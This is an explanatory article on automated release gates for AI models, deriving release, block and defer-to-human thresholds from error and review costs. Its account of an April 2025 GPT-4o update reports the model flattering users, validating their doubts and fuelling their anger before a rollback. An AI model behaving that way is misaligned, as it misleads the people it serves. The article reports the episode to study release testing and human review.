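# When an automated release gate should defer to humans: abstention thresholds for AI model releases

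## What a release gate decides and where humans come in

A release gate is an automated procedure that uses test results to decide whether a new AI model, or a new version of one, may be released. The idea comes from software engineering, where automated checkpoints called quality gates check code changes before they reach customers. An AI release gate has less reliable evidence to work with, because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and some of what matters most, such as whether the model flatters people or will help with a crime, has no exact test. The gate therefore needs a third option besides releasing and blocking. It can *defer*, which means leaving the decision to human reviewers. In the theory of such decisions, deferring is also called abstention or "rejection", so "rejecting" a case there does not mean blocking it.

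The *candidate* is the model, model version or whole AI system submitted to the gate. It often includes more than the model. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, lists prompts, runtime images, tools, permissions and approval policies among the items that a release may have to track. Changes outside the model can cause serious problems. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced a month of complaints about its coding products to three separate changes, none of which affected the API, the interface through which developers reach the model directly. A candidate is *unsafe* if it would breach the stated release standard, regardless of its test results.

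*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) formally defines a gate as a rule for admitting AI-produced artefacts, together with a declared fallback for those it doesn't admit, such as regeneration, manual work or escalation to a person. People tend to forget the fallback, but it can also get cases wrong, so its quality needs its own evidence. A company can't assume that human reviewers stop every unsafe candidate that reaches them. It can measure the share they stop, called the *catch rate*, by slipping *seeded cases*, which have a known defect, into the review queue.

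### The evidence, and why pass or fail is not enough

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company checks before it updates a chat model. Offline evaluations test the candidate on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations test whether it meets a safety standard, focusing mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and can block a launch. Experienced staff spend time talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Then a small A/B test gives the new version to a few users and compares their ratings and usage with those for the old one.

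In April 2025 these sources disagreed about an update to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model. The offline results generally looked good and the A/B users liked the new version, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No deployment test measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI launched the update, found within days that the model was validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger, and began a full rollback three days after completing the rollout. It later described the launch as "the wrong call". The update is a good example of a candidate that fits neither label, because its metrics were favourable but experienced testers had a doubt they couldn't explain. The case doesn't clearly support deferring to humans, though, because people made the bad decision to launch.

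Evidence can also be weak when none of it conflicts. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, took the logs of a business-analysis agent with 1,136 users and randomly split the users into two halves 4,000 times. The halves differed only by chance, so any alarm was false. A standard test that treated each turn of conversation as independent raised at least one alarm in 98% of the splits, since a few heavy users can move a rate. A corrected test, which grouped turns by user, reduced false alarms to 4.5%. Even then, the gate had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failed turns only if the rate went up by at least 3.2 percentage points from a base of 3.6%, which is nearly double.

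A gate with only two outcomes must promote or reject a candidate even when the test results are inconclusive. *AgentDevel* (2026), a system for improving AI agents step by step, checks which examples flipped between passing and failing from the current version to the new one, then promotes or discards the new version. This keeps the version history tidy but provides no third outcome for inconclusive results. Without one, a gate can promote versions that are worse. In a simulation in *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026), a simple rule that tolerated a 3-point drop in the observed pass rate promoted 29% of candidates with a real 5-point drop when it had 200 test cases, and 42% when it had 20.

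*RAGWarrant* (Krueger, Krause and Pocquette, 2026) describes a gate with a separate outcome for unresolved evidence. The gate handles changes to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, in which a language model answers from documents it has looked up. It promotes a change only if the lower end of the confidence interval for answer quality stays within a loss margin that the team declared beforehand, and the change also reduces cost or time. If the interval straddles the margin, the result is "inconclusive", and the team keeps the old version while it collects more data. When there is time, collecting more data is often better than deferring to people. Deferral makes sense when people can contribute something that another run of the same tests would not.

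### Three scales of release

These gates work at three scales, and the number of cases differs so much between scales that advice for one may be useless at another.

At the smallest scale, the gate judges single outputs, of which there are very many. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study a workflow in which one AI component writes an answer and another scores it. If the score reaches a threshold within the allowed number of attempts, the workflow releases the answer. Otherwise, a human expert takes the task. They set the threshold using expert judgments of pilot answers. On questions about financial reports, the share of tasks the workflow could handle alone rose from 2.5% to 24% as they collected more of these judgments, which still left about three quarters to people. About 1.2% of released answers contained errors, against a tolerance of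 5%. Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, describe a similar gate for scientific computations. It releases a result only if the estimated probability that the result is invalid is below a threshold based on how bad each possible mistake would be.

The middle scale is the routine version update. A team may see dozens or hundreds of these, enough to build a record of past cases but few enough that the record must be used carefully. Maiorano, whose gates are described next, counted more than 20 internal releases in four weeks. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Companies that rent a model also face updates, because the provider can change it, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that they run their own gates. It recommends testing each category of risk separately, since a better overall score can hide a broken output format or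 a new security hole.

Launches of frontier models, a lab's most capable new systems, are rare and high-stakes. For these launches, OpenAI adds checks for severe harms, such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model. Because there are so few launches, they provide little data for setting a threshold that needs hundreds of past cases.

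### Three gates with a middle outcome

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, March 2026) describes a gate for a marketing-analytics chat system built from several AI agents. Each code merge triggers a run through a bank of test questions, which grew from 59 to 133 over the study. The gate computes five measures and promotes the build if all five meet their targets. If any measure falls below 70% of its target, the gate rolls the build back, which here means refusing it immediately. Otherwise, the gate holds the build for engineers to review.

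| Measure | Target | Rollback below | Worst of 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without failure | at least 80% | 56% | 91.5% |
| Context kept across research turns | at least 90% | 63% | 100% |
| Response time, 95th percentile | under 15 s | unclear | 14.6 s |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% | 66.5% | 96% |
| Answers citing evidence where needed | at least 80% | 56% | 50% |

(The 70% rule makes little sense for response time, where lower is better. Read literally, the published pseudocode would roll back a build for being fast, and the actual runs plainly did not work that way.)

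The task success target is 80% because success normally ran at 92–95%, which leaves room for harder questions. The response time target reflects early trials, in which users gave up when they had to wait longer than 15 seconds. The 70% line is meant to separate broken subsystems from near misses, but it has no derivation, and some of its results are odd. Maiorano describes the safety target as near-zero tolerance, yet a build that fails a third of its safety tests lands in the same hold band as one that misses the target by a single question.

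We also can't tell from the record whether the threshold is in the right place. The first two of the 38 runs ended in rollback, both because only half the answers that needed evidence cited any. The other 36 ended in promotion, so no run ended in a hold. Maiorano points out that without the evidence measure the gate would have promoted both bad builds, and takes this as support for the threshold. It does support having the measure, but no run scored between 50% and 86% on it, so a rollback threshold of 51%, or one of 80% with no hold band, would have given the same 38 decisions.

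The August successor, *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026), reports the opposite problem, many holds. It tests the same system in three layers, which use fixed questions, wandering multi-turn conversations, and simulated users who each have a goal. A layer promotes when all its checks pass, holds when some fail but the overall pass rate is at least 60%, and rolls back below that. By design, a rollback in any layer blocks the release, and any hold sends it to engineers. In practice, only the first layer acts as an automatic gate so far, and the other two inform a manual decision. The first layer held 29 of 83 runs and rolled back none. The simulated-user layer promoted only 1 of 21 runs, held 13 and rolled back 7.

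Maiorano gives no reason for setting the rollback line at 60%. Eleven of the 13 holds had pass rates between 60% and 64%, so a line at 65% would have turned them all into rollbacks. The tests are also too imprecise to distinguish pass rates that close together. The one promoted run passed 70% of its 108 scenarios, exactly the bar for promotion, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 60% to 77%, which covers nearly the whole range in which the gate would have held it. The new rollback rule depends only on the pass rate, so it would presumably have held the two builds that the March gate rolled back, since both had completed 100% of their tasks.

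AGO, the gate that Zeloni and colleagues built for an Italian consulting firm's assessments of RAG systems, has four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. It first assigns an outcome to each case. It blocks a case that fails a critical check, such as one for leaked personal data, and sends a case with any other failure that counts to manual review. A case with no measurements is not evaluable. One blocked case then blocks the whole run, and one case that needs review or could not be evaluated sends an otherwise clean run to the consultants, who look at everything the gate does not promote.

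AGO's most useful rule is "no implicit pass", which means that missing evidence can never lead to promotion. If the language model that grades the answers returns a malformed score, AGO marks the check as failed and asks for a person, whereas a careless pipeline might fill in a zero or average over the gap. AGO thus keeps missing results separate from bad ones. Deferring to a person when evidence is missing seems right in principle and at any scale. The rule is less helpful when the evidence is complete but mediocre, and there AGO's caution can send many runs to human review. Suppose each test case passes 99% of the time, independently of the others. A run of 100 cases then has no failures only 37% of the time, and all other runs go to people. AGO also compares the new version statistically with the old one, but somebody has to choose the cut-offs for that comparison too.

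One gate never returned its middle outcome, another returned it for most of its hardest tests, and a third could easily return it for most good candidates. None of the three bases the edges of its middle region on the costs of mistakes and reviews, which leaves open where those edges should lie.

### A running example

In this invented example, a company has tested 400 candidates over about a year and knows how each turned out. Its gate sorts candidates into four bands by how risky they look, using only the test results.

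| Band | Past candidates | Of these unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest-looking) | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| 3 | 60 | 8 | 13% |
| 4 (riskiest) | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All | 400 | 32 | 8% |

These 400 past candidates, whose outcomes are known, are the *calibration set* the company uses to set its thresholds. New candidates arrive at 8 a week. To use the table to forecast their outcomes, the company has to assume *exchangeability*, meaning that the past and new cases would have been just as likely to arrive in any other order. That assumption can fail when a candidate is a new kind of model or comes from a team that has learned what the tests measure.

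The gate compares each candidate's estimated probability of being unsafe with two thresholds. It releases the candidate automatically if the probability is below the *release threshold*, blocks it automatically if the probability is above the *block threshold*, and sends it to human reviewers if the probability falls between them, in the *deferral band*. Suppose the company sets the release threshold at 2% and the block threshold at 30%, only because those values look sensible. The gate then releases band 1, blocks band 4, and sends bands 2 and 3 to reviewers. The *deferral rate*, the share of candidates sent to reviewers, is 160 out of 400, or 40%. *Coverage*, the share the gate decides itself, is the other 60%. (A risk–coverage curve, which plots how risk grows as a gate releases more, counts only automatic releases as coverage, here 50%.) *Selective risk*, the share of unsafe candidates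 among automatic releases, is 1 in 200, or 0.5%.

That one unsafe candidate is a *false release*. The 20 sound candidates in band 4 are *false blocks*. Another 11 unsafe candidates go to reviewers, and how many of them are released depends on the catch rate. The company counts a false release as costing 100 units, a false block 10 and a review 2.

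## Setting the thresholds from the costs of error and review

The 2% and 30% thresholds in the running example were guesses. A company that can estimate the costs of a false release, a false block and a review can calculate both thresholds instead. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the inputs, since the calculation itself takes only a few lines of algebra.

### Chow's rule

The theory began with machines that read printed text. When the ink has faded or smudged, a character may look like two different letters, and the machine can either guess or decline to read it. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, assigned a cost to each possible outcome and chose the action with the lowest expected cost. The result, Chow's rule, defers a case when the best automatic decision has a higher expected cost than deferral.

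Suppose every error costs 1, a correct decision costs nothing and a deferral costs c. If the machine's best guess has probability q of being right, acting on it costs 1 − q on average, so the machine should defer when 1 − q is greater than c. With c at 0.2, it should act only on guesses that are at least 80% likely to be right. When there are just two possible answers, the likelier one is right at least half the time, so deferral can't lower the average cost once c reaches 0.5. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020), like most work on the subject, considers only values of c below 0.5.

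Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, gives the general form, in which different errors can have different costs. The proof is a single step. The total cost is a sum over cases, and the decision on one case changes only that case's term, so taking the cheaper action in each case minimises the total. (The step assumes that deferring one candidate doesn't make it harder to review another, which stops being true when reviewers are overloaded.)

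The threshold also determines how many reviews the company will accept to prevent one more error. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's 1970 result linking the threshold to the slope of the curve of errors against deferrals. The first deferrals remove the most errors, and each further one removes fewer. The running example follows this pattern if every candidate that skips review is released. Reviewing the 40 candidates in band 4 stops 20 unsafe releases, or one for every two reviews. The 60 reviews in band 3 stop 8, the 100 in band 2 stop 3, and the 200 in band 1 stop 1. The costs of errors and reviews determine which bands are worth reviewing.

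### Two thresholds for two kinds of error

A release gate can make two mistakes, and they rarely cost the same. Let p be the probability that a candidate is unsafe, L_R the cost of a false release, L_B the cost of a false block and c the cost of a review. Assume for now that reviewers always reach the right decision. (If they miss some unsafe candidates, deferral costs more than c.) The three options then have these expected costs:

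- release: p × L_R
- block: (1 − p) × L_B
- review: c

Releasing has an expected cost no higher than reviewing when p is at most c/L_R, the release threshold. Blocking has an expected cost no higher than reviewing when p is at least 1 − c/L_B, the block threshold. If the costs are L_R = 100 for a false release, L_B = 10 for a false block and c = 2 for a review, the thresholds are 2/100 = 2% and 1 − 2/10 = 80%.

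| Band | Share unsafe | Cost of releasing | Cost of blocking | Cost of reviewing | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 9.95 | 2 | release |
| 2 | 3% | 3 | 9.7 | 2 | review |
| 3 | 13% | 13.3 | 8.7 | 2 | review |
| 4 | 50% | 50 | 5 | 2 | review |

The gate releases band 1 and defers the other 200 candidates, so its deferral rate is 50%. It blocks nothing by itself, even in the band where half the candidates are unsafe, because the other half are sound and blocking the whole band would cost 5 units per candidate, compared with 2 for review. The margin is smallest in band 2, where review saves only 1 unit per candidate.

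Over the 400 past candidates, these thresholds would have cost 500 units: 100 for the one false release and 400 for the reviews. Thresholds of 2% and 30% would have cost 620, because they save 40 reviews but add 20 false blocks. Reviewing everything would have cost 800. Without reviews, the best policy would have been to release bands 1 and 2 and block the rest, which would have cost 1,120.

As the review cost c rises, the two thresholds move towards each other. They meet, and the deferral band disappears, when c/L_R equals 1 − c/L_B, which happens at c = L_R × L_B / (L_R + L_B), or 9.1 units here. Above that value no candidate is worth reviewing, and the gate needs only one threshold, at p = L_B / (L_R + L_B), or 9.1%. (The two figures match only because L_R is 100.) The limit on c is always lower than L_B, so a review that costs more than a false block is never worthwhile, however bad a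 false release would be, because blocking the candidate would cost less.

The value a company assigns to correct decisions can also eliminate the deferral band. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, derived a two-threshold rule of this kind and tested it on a neural network that diagnosed diabetes from the records of 768 women. Only three of the seven sets of costs produced a deferral band. In one of the other four, a missed case of diabetes cost 50, a false alarm cost 25 and a deferral cost 12.5, but correct diagnoses also earned 50 or 25. Doubling the error costs created a band between scores of 0.20 and 0.25, and multiplying them by eight widened it to between 0.10 and 0.90.

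The band was so hard to open because Tortorella gives a deferred case none of the benefit of a correct diagnosis, even though someone will presumably diagnose the patient later. A company would make the same mistake if it counted a release's whole value as lost whenever it sent a candidate to review. A good reviewer will still approve a sound candidate, just later, so c should include only the cost of the delay.

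### How accurately the company must know its costs

Only the ratios between the costs matter, so a company doesn't need to price a false release in money. It can ask how many reviews it would do to prevent one. In the running example, the company would do 50 reviews to prevent a false release and 5 to prevent a false block.

People could easily misjudge L_R, the first of those numbers, by a factor of ten. If the company put it at 1,000 instead of 100, the release threshold would fall to 0.2%, and all 400 candidates, including those in band 1, would go to review. If the company put it at 10, the threshold would rise to 20%, and the gate would release 360 candidates, 12 of them unsafe. The block threshold would stay at 80% in both cases because it doesn't depend on L_R.

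Underestimating L_R is worse than overestimating it. If the true value is 100, the overestimate raises the total cost from 500 to 800, while the underestimate raises it to 1,280. In general, overestimating L_R wastes at most one review per candidate, but the loss from underestimating it has no such limit. A company that is unsure should therefore err on the high side, at least as long as its reviewers can keep up.

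Smaller misjudgments of the costs may not change any decision. Each decision depends only on which side of each threshold a candidate falls, and with four bands the thresholds can move a lot before any candidate changes sides. In the running example, any L_R between 67 and 400 leads to the same decisions, and so does any L_B above 4. It helps to work out these ranges before arguing about the costs, because people who disagree about whether a false release costs 80 or 300 may want the same gate.

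The formulas can also be used to calculate costs from thresholds. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives both versions. When a review costs the same for sound and unsafe candidates, the formulas for costs reduce to L_R = c / (release threshold) and L_B = c / (1 − block threshold). With the original block threshold of 30%, a false block costs 2/0.7, or 2.9 units, compared with 2 for a review. If a team believes a false block costs 10, then 30% is too low. This check works only for thresholds on a probability. Maiorano's rollback line is set at 70% of a target score, so a team would have to work out how often builds with that score turn out to be bad before it could calculate a cost.

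### Caps in place of costs

Some companies will not agree on a cost for a false release, or will not want to write one down. They can instead cap either the selective risk or the deferral rate. Chow offered a similar alternative alongside the original rule, which was to minimize the error rate for a given deferral rate.

In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) compare the cost-based version of the problem described above with two others. The "bounded-improvement" version caps the selective risk and maximises coverage. The "bounded-abstention" version guarantees a minimum coverage, and so caps the deferral rate, while minimising the selective risk. They prove that all three lead to the same strategy. It ranks cases by the expected loss of the best automatic decision, decides those below a cut-off automatically and defers those above it. For cases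 exactly at the cut-off, it chooses at random with a fixed probability. Setting a cap is therefore another way to pick the cut-off, and each cap implies a cost of deferral. In an earlier paper, *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, Franc and Prusa derived an explicit relation between the cost of deferral and the target risk.

Suppose the company in the running example caps selective risk at 1%. Releasing only band 1 gives a risk of 0.5%, but adding all of band 2 raises it to 4 in 300, or 1.3%, which exceeds the cap. If the gate instead adds a random half of band 2, it releases 250 candidates, of which 2.5 are expected to be unsafe, or exactly 1%. This puts the cut-off at band 2's risk of 3%. Since a review costs 2 units, the company is acting as if a false release cost 2/0.03, or about 67 units. Few companies would want to tell a team that its model was sent to review at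 random. They can keep all of band 2 in review and accept lower coverage, or sort candidates more finely so that fewer of them tie.

The cap in the example is easy to misread because it applies to the average risk over all releases. The gate reaches a selective risk of 1% by releasing some candidates with a 3% risk alongside many with 0.5%. If the company means that no single release may carry more than a 1% risk, it needs a release threshold of 1%. A cap on selective risk also doesn't determine when to block, because selective risk counts only releases. The company would need a second limit for that, such as a cap on the share of automatically blocked candidates that are sound.

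Suppose instead that the company caps the deferral rate at 25%, or 100 of the 400. It should first review the bands where the best automatic decision costs most, starting with band 3 (8.7 units each), then band 4 (5), then band 2 (3). So it reviews bands 3 and 4 and releases bands 1 and 2, which leads to four false releases. The cap has the same effect as a higher cost per review.

This ranking still depends on the costs of the two errors. A company with only 40 reviews available would use them all on band 4, where the gate is least certain, if it considered both errors equally bad. With error costs of 100 and 10, it would use them all on band 3 instead. The caps in Franc and colleagues make it unnecessary to put a cost on a review, but someone still has to decide how much worse one error is than the other.

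Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) also try to avoid that comparison in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*. Their method separately caps the shares of positive and negative cases it defers, then looks for the pair of thresholds that best separates the two classes within those caps. On an abalone dataset in which positives were rare, an older method with an overall cap of 10% deferred 30% of the positives and had a sensitivity (the share of positives it identified) of 46%. The new method deferred 9% of the positives and had a sensitivity of 78%.

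Most of that gain seems to come from an unfair comparison, because the older method was set up as if both errors cost the same. When Guan and colleagues set the cost of a missed positive at twice that of a false alarm, the older method's sensitivity also reached 78%, and it separated the classes equally well. A rough guess at the cost ratio worked as well there as not specifying one. Their caps also fit a release gate badly. The gate in the running example sends 31 of its 32 unsafe candidates to review, which is what the company wants if its reviewers are good. A low cap on that share would force the gate to decide more of them itself.

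### Errors in the estimated risk

The analysis above treats p as known, but the gate has only an estimate. The effect of an error depends on how close the estimate is to a threshold. If the gate estimated the risk in band 2 at 1.5% instead of 3%, it would release the whole band, adding three false releases. Its estimate for band 4 could be off by 25 percentage points in either direction without changing any decision. Because a false release is so harmful, the release threshold is close to zero, where an error of one or two percentage points can be as large as the threshold itself.

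*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that adding a fixed bias to every estimate has the same effect as moving the threshold by that amount, and that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias. A constant error is therefore the easiest kind to correct, because a company that knows its bias can move the threshold back.

Errors in probability estimates usually vary from case to case, so moving a single threshold may not help. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) gives an example with two overlapping classes. Where they overlap, the classifier overestimates the probability of one class and underestimates that of the other. Chow's rule then accepts cases of the first class that it should defer, and defers cases of the second that it should accept. Raising the common threshold fixes the first problem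 but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse. The solution is to set a separate threshold for each class, higher for the one whose probability is overestimated and lower for the other.

Fumera and colleagues tested this on 10,944 pixels from remote-sensing images of English farmland, which two classifiers sorted into five types such as potatoes and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave a better trade-off between accuracy and deferral than Chow's rule at deferral rates up to 20%. The argument for separate thresholds doesn't depend on this experiment, which was biased in their favor. Fumera and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same test pixels that they used to measure accuracy, and a method with five thresholds to adjust will gain more from that than a method with one.

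A release gate already has separate thresholds for releasing and blocking, and the same reasoning suggests separate thresholds for different kinds of candidate. Suppose the gate reports double the true risk for prompt changes and half the true risk for new base models. The correct release threshold, applied to the reported figure, is then 4% for prompt changes and 1% for base models, and any common threshold is wrong for at least one of them. The drawback is that the company must divide its 400 past candidates, only 32 of which were unsafe, into smaller groups.

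Some candidates may have no relevant record to correct. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the evidence points both ways, from novelty rejection, where the case lies in a region with little or no training data. Chow's rule handles ambiguity if p is roughly right, but it doesn't protect against novelty. A new kind of model may receive a very low p only because the tests were built for older kinds. A gate therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar candidates, and it should defer them whatever their estimated risk.

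Another approach avoids estimating p. The rule depends only on which side of each threshold p falls, so Charoenphakdee and colleagues train classifiers to predict that directly. In the running example, one classifier would learn whether p is above 2% and another whether it is above 80%. The weights on training errors set each threshold. At 2%, missing an unsafe candidate counts 49 times as much as a false alarm, and at 80% a false alarm counts four times as much as a miss. This approach makes sense when examples are plentiful but the estimated probabilities are unreliable, as they often are with deep neural networks. A company with only 32 unsafe candidates on record would struggle to train either classifier.

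### Letting a language model decide when to defer

A team could also skip the formulas, show the evidence to a language model and ask it whether to act or call a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make that choice. In each task, the model predicted a decision that people had made. The four main domains were hotel bookings (kept or cancelled), loan applications (approved or not), Wikipedia comments (labelled toxic or not) and films (which of two a viewer would rate higher). They used a fifth domain, whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, as a side check.

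The model first made a prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. The prompt also stated how accurate a simple rule was for similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. This let the experimenters separate a model's willingness to take risks from its confidence in its own answers. For each model, they fitted a line relating the rule's stated accuracy to how often the model escalated, and used it to find the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time, which they call the implicit threshold.

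If an error costs R times as much as an escalation, Chow's rule puts the correct threshold at 1 − 1/R. Run backwards, the formula gives the value of R that would justify each model's behaviour:

| Model | Implicit threshold | R that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
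| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more often than not even when its prediction was certain to be right. Several of the escalation curves went up and down, so a straight line fits them poorly and the exact thresholds are uncertain. The thresholds still vary widely, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, both from OpenAI, differ by 38 percentage points. In the running example, a false release costs the company as much as 50 reviews, which calls for a threshold of 98%. Llama 4 Maverick, the most cautious model with a threshold below 100%, would act at four times the error rate that the company can accept.

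All six models tested on the self-driving dilemmas escalated at least two thirds of the time, and the accuracy figure had little effect on most of them.

The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments.

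The experimenters then tried to correct the thresholds by telling two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They counted how often each model made the lower-cost choice. For Qwen3.5-9B, the cost information alone raised this share from 62% to 64%, and extended reasoning alone left it at 62%, but the two together raised it to 79%. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 76% with the cost information, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. The runs with extended reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. Both models are also well behind the best now available, which may need less help.

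Fine-tuning worked much better when the prompt stated the accuracy. The experimenters trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by R and compare the result with 1. The trained model then made almost every decision correctly across six values of R, including in the film domain, which they had left out of the training. When they removed the accuracy from the prompt, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84% in the two domains they checked, and to between 48% and 68% when R was 4. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but used an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%.

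So the training taught the model to do a multiplication that takes one line of code, but did not improve its estimates of p. A release gate can compare p with the thresholds in ordinary code, where anyone can check which costs it uses. If the gate uses a language model at all, it should be only as one source of evidence about p, and the company has to test that evidence against past outcomes, as with any other source.

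## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

The cost rule compares its thresholds with p, the probability that a candidate is unsafe, but a test suite produces only a count of failures. In the running example, the company estimated p by checking how often past candidates in the same band had turned out unsafe. It can also calculate p from the candidate's own test results. That calculation shows when more tests would settle a case that would otherwise go to a reviewer.

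### From failures to a probability

Suppose the release standard allows harmful answers to at most 3% of requests of a certain kind, so a candidate is unsafe if its true failure rate is above 3%. One candidate fails 2 of 200 tests and another fails 4 of 400. Both have a measured failure rate of 1%, but the uncertainty, meaning the range of true rates that fit the results, is wider for the first because it had fewer tests. The gate needs a third quantity, the probability that the true rate is above 3%.

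A beta-binomial model provides it. The model assumes that the tests are independent and that each fails with the same unknown probability. It starts from a prior, which describes how likely each failure rate was before testing. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k failures in n tests, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and p is the share of it that lies above 3%. (For 2 failures in 200, the spreadsheet formula is 1−BETA.DIST(0.03, 3, 199, TRUE).)

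| | 2 failures in 200 | 4 failures in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| 95% interval for the true rate | 0.3% to 3.5% | 0.4% to 2.5% |
| Probability that the true rate exceeds 3% | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| Decision with thresholds of 2% and 80% | defer | release |

Repeating this calculation for every possible number of failures converts the two thresholds into failure counts. With 200 tests, the gate releases at 0 or 1 failures, defers at 2 to 7 and blocks at 8 or more. With 400 tests, it releases at up to 5 failures, defers at 6 to 14 and blocks at 15 or more. A candidate with a true failure rate of 1% would be released after 40% of 200-test runs and 79% of 400-test runs, and nearly all the remaining runs would lead to human review. Doubling the tests would therefore avoid about 39 reviews for every 100 such candidates.

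Whether that is worth doing depends on what the tests cost. For the candidate with 2 failures in 200, another 200 tests have a 66% chance, under the model, of bringing p below the release threshold. The expected saving, net of the remaining risk of a false release, is 0.85 units, and a review costs 2 units. The company should therefore run the extra tests first if they cost less than about two fifths of a review. Automated questions will usually meet that condition, but long agent tasks that an expert has to grade may not.

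The weakest part of the calculation is the uniform prior. It implies a 97% chance, before any testing, that the candidate breaches the 3% limit, whereas only 8% of the company's past candidates were unsafe. A prior that matches this 8% is equivalent to adding 82 clean tests to the uniform one. With this prior, 2 failures in 200 tests give a 0.9% probability of a breach instead of 5.8%, and the gate releases the candidate. Zeloni and colleagues chose a uniform prior for AGO so that the evidence about a candidate comes only from its own run. That makes sense for a new kind of candidate but is probably too cautious for a routine update. Because the prior can change the gate's decision, the company should choose it before seeing the results.

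### How many tests are enough

The calculation is even simpler when no test fails. If the true failure rate is r, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − r)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, n must be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%. That takes 59 tests without a failure for a 5% limit, 99 for 3% and 299 for 1%. The rule of three approximates the upper limit as 3/n.

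The number of clean tests required grows quickly for rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 2,995 clean tests to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and nearly 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A clean result on AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, shows only that the failure rate is below 0.57%. This is strong evidence about common failures, but weak evidence about failures that would matter even at a rate of one in 10,000.

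These counts also hold only if the tests are independent, which they rarely are. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that passes one version tends to pass the others. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 400 tests count as about 118. By a rough calculation, this raises the probability of a breach for the candidate with 4 failures in 400 from 0.7% to about 15%, so the gate should defer it to humans after all.

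The problem is worse for red teaming. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one after reading the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different expert, or with one who has no memory of the first attempt.

Repeating the same prompts doesn't help much if the company cares about requests outside the test suite. More runs give a better estimate of the failure rate on the repeated prompts, but only new prompts show how much the rate varies from one request to another. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that evaluators may not make clear whether they are estimating accuracy on the test prompts or on the wider range of possible requests.

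### Comparing a new version with the old one

Many gates check whether a candidate is worse than the version it would replace. This usually takes far more tests than checking one version against a fixed limit, because both failure rates are uncertain. Kaur calculates that 299 tests without a failure are enough to put a failure rate below 1%, but that a gate needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new one has halved a 1% rate.

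AGO, the gate for document-answering systems, makes this comparison with a beta-binomial model. It sorts test cases into categories, estimates a pass rate for each and combines them into a weighted average. It then calculates the regression risk:

ρ = P(p_B < p_A − δ | data)

Here p_A is the old version's pass rate, p_B is the new version's, and δ is the smallest drop that matters, by default 3 percentage points. This ρ is unrelated to the correlation above. By default, this part of the gate blocks the new version if the risk is at least 0.8, sends it to manual review if the risk is at least 0.5 but below 0.8, and promotes it otherwise.

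These default cut-offs are odd because they treat a false block as two and a half times as bad as a false release. Under the cost formulas, a release threshold of 50% makes sense if a false release costs twice as much as a review, and a block threshold of 80% makes sense if a false block costs five times as much as a review. Zeloni and colleagues argue that false releases are worse, because a missed regression causes an incident in production, while an unnecessary review only takes up a consultant's time.

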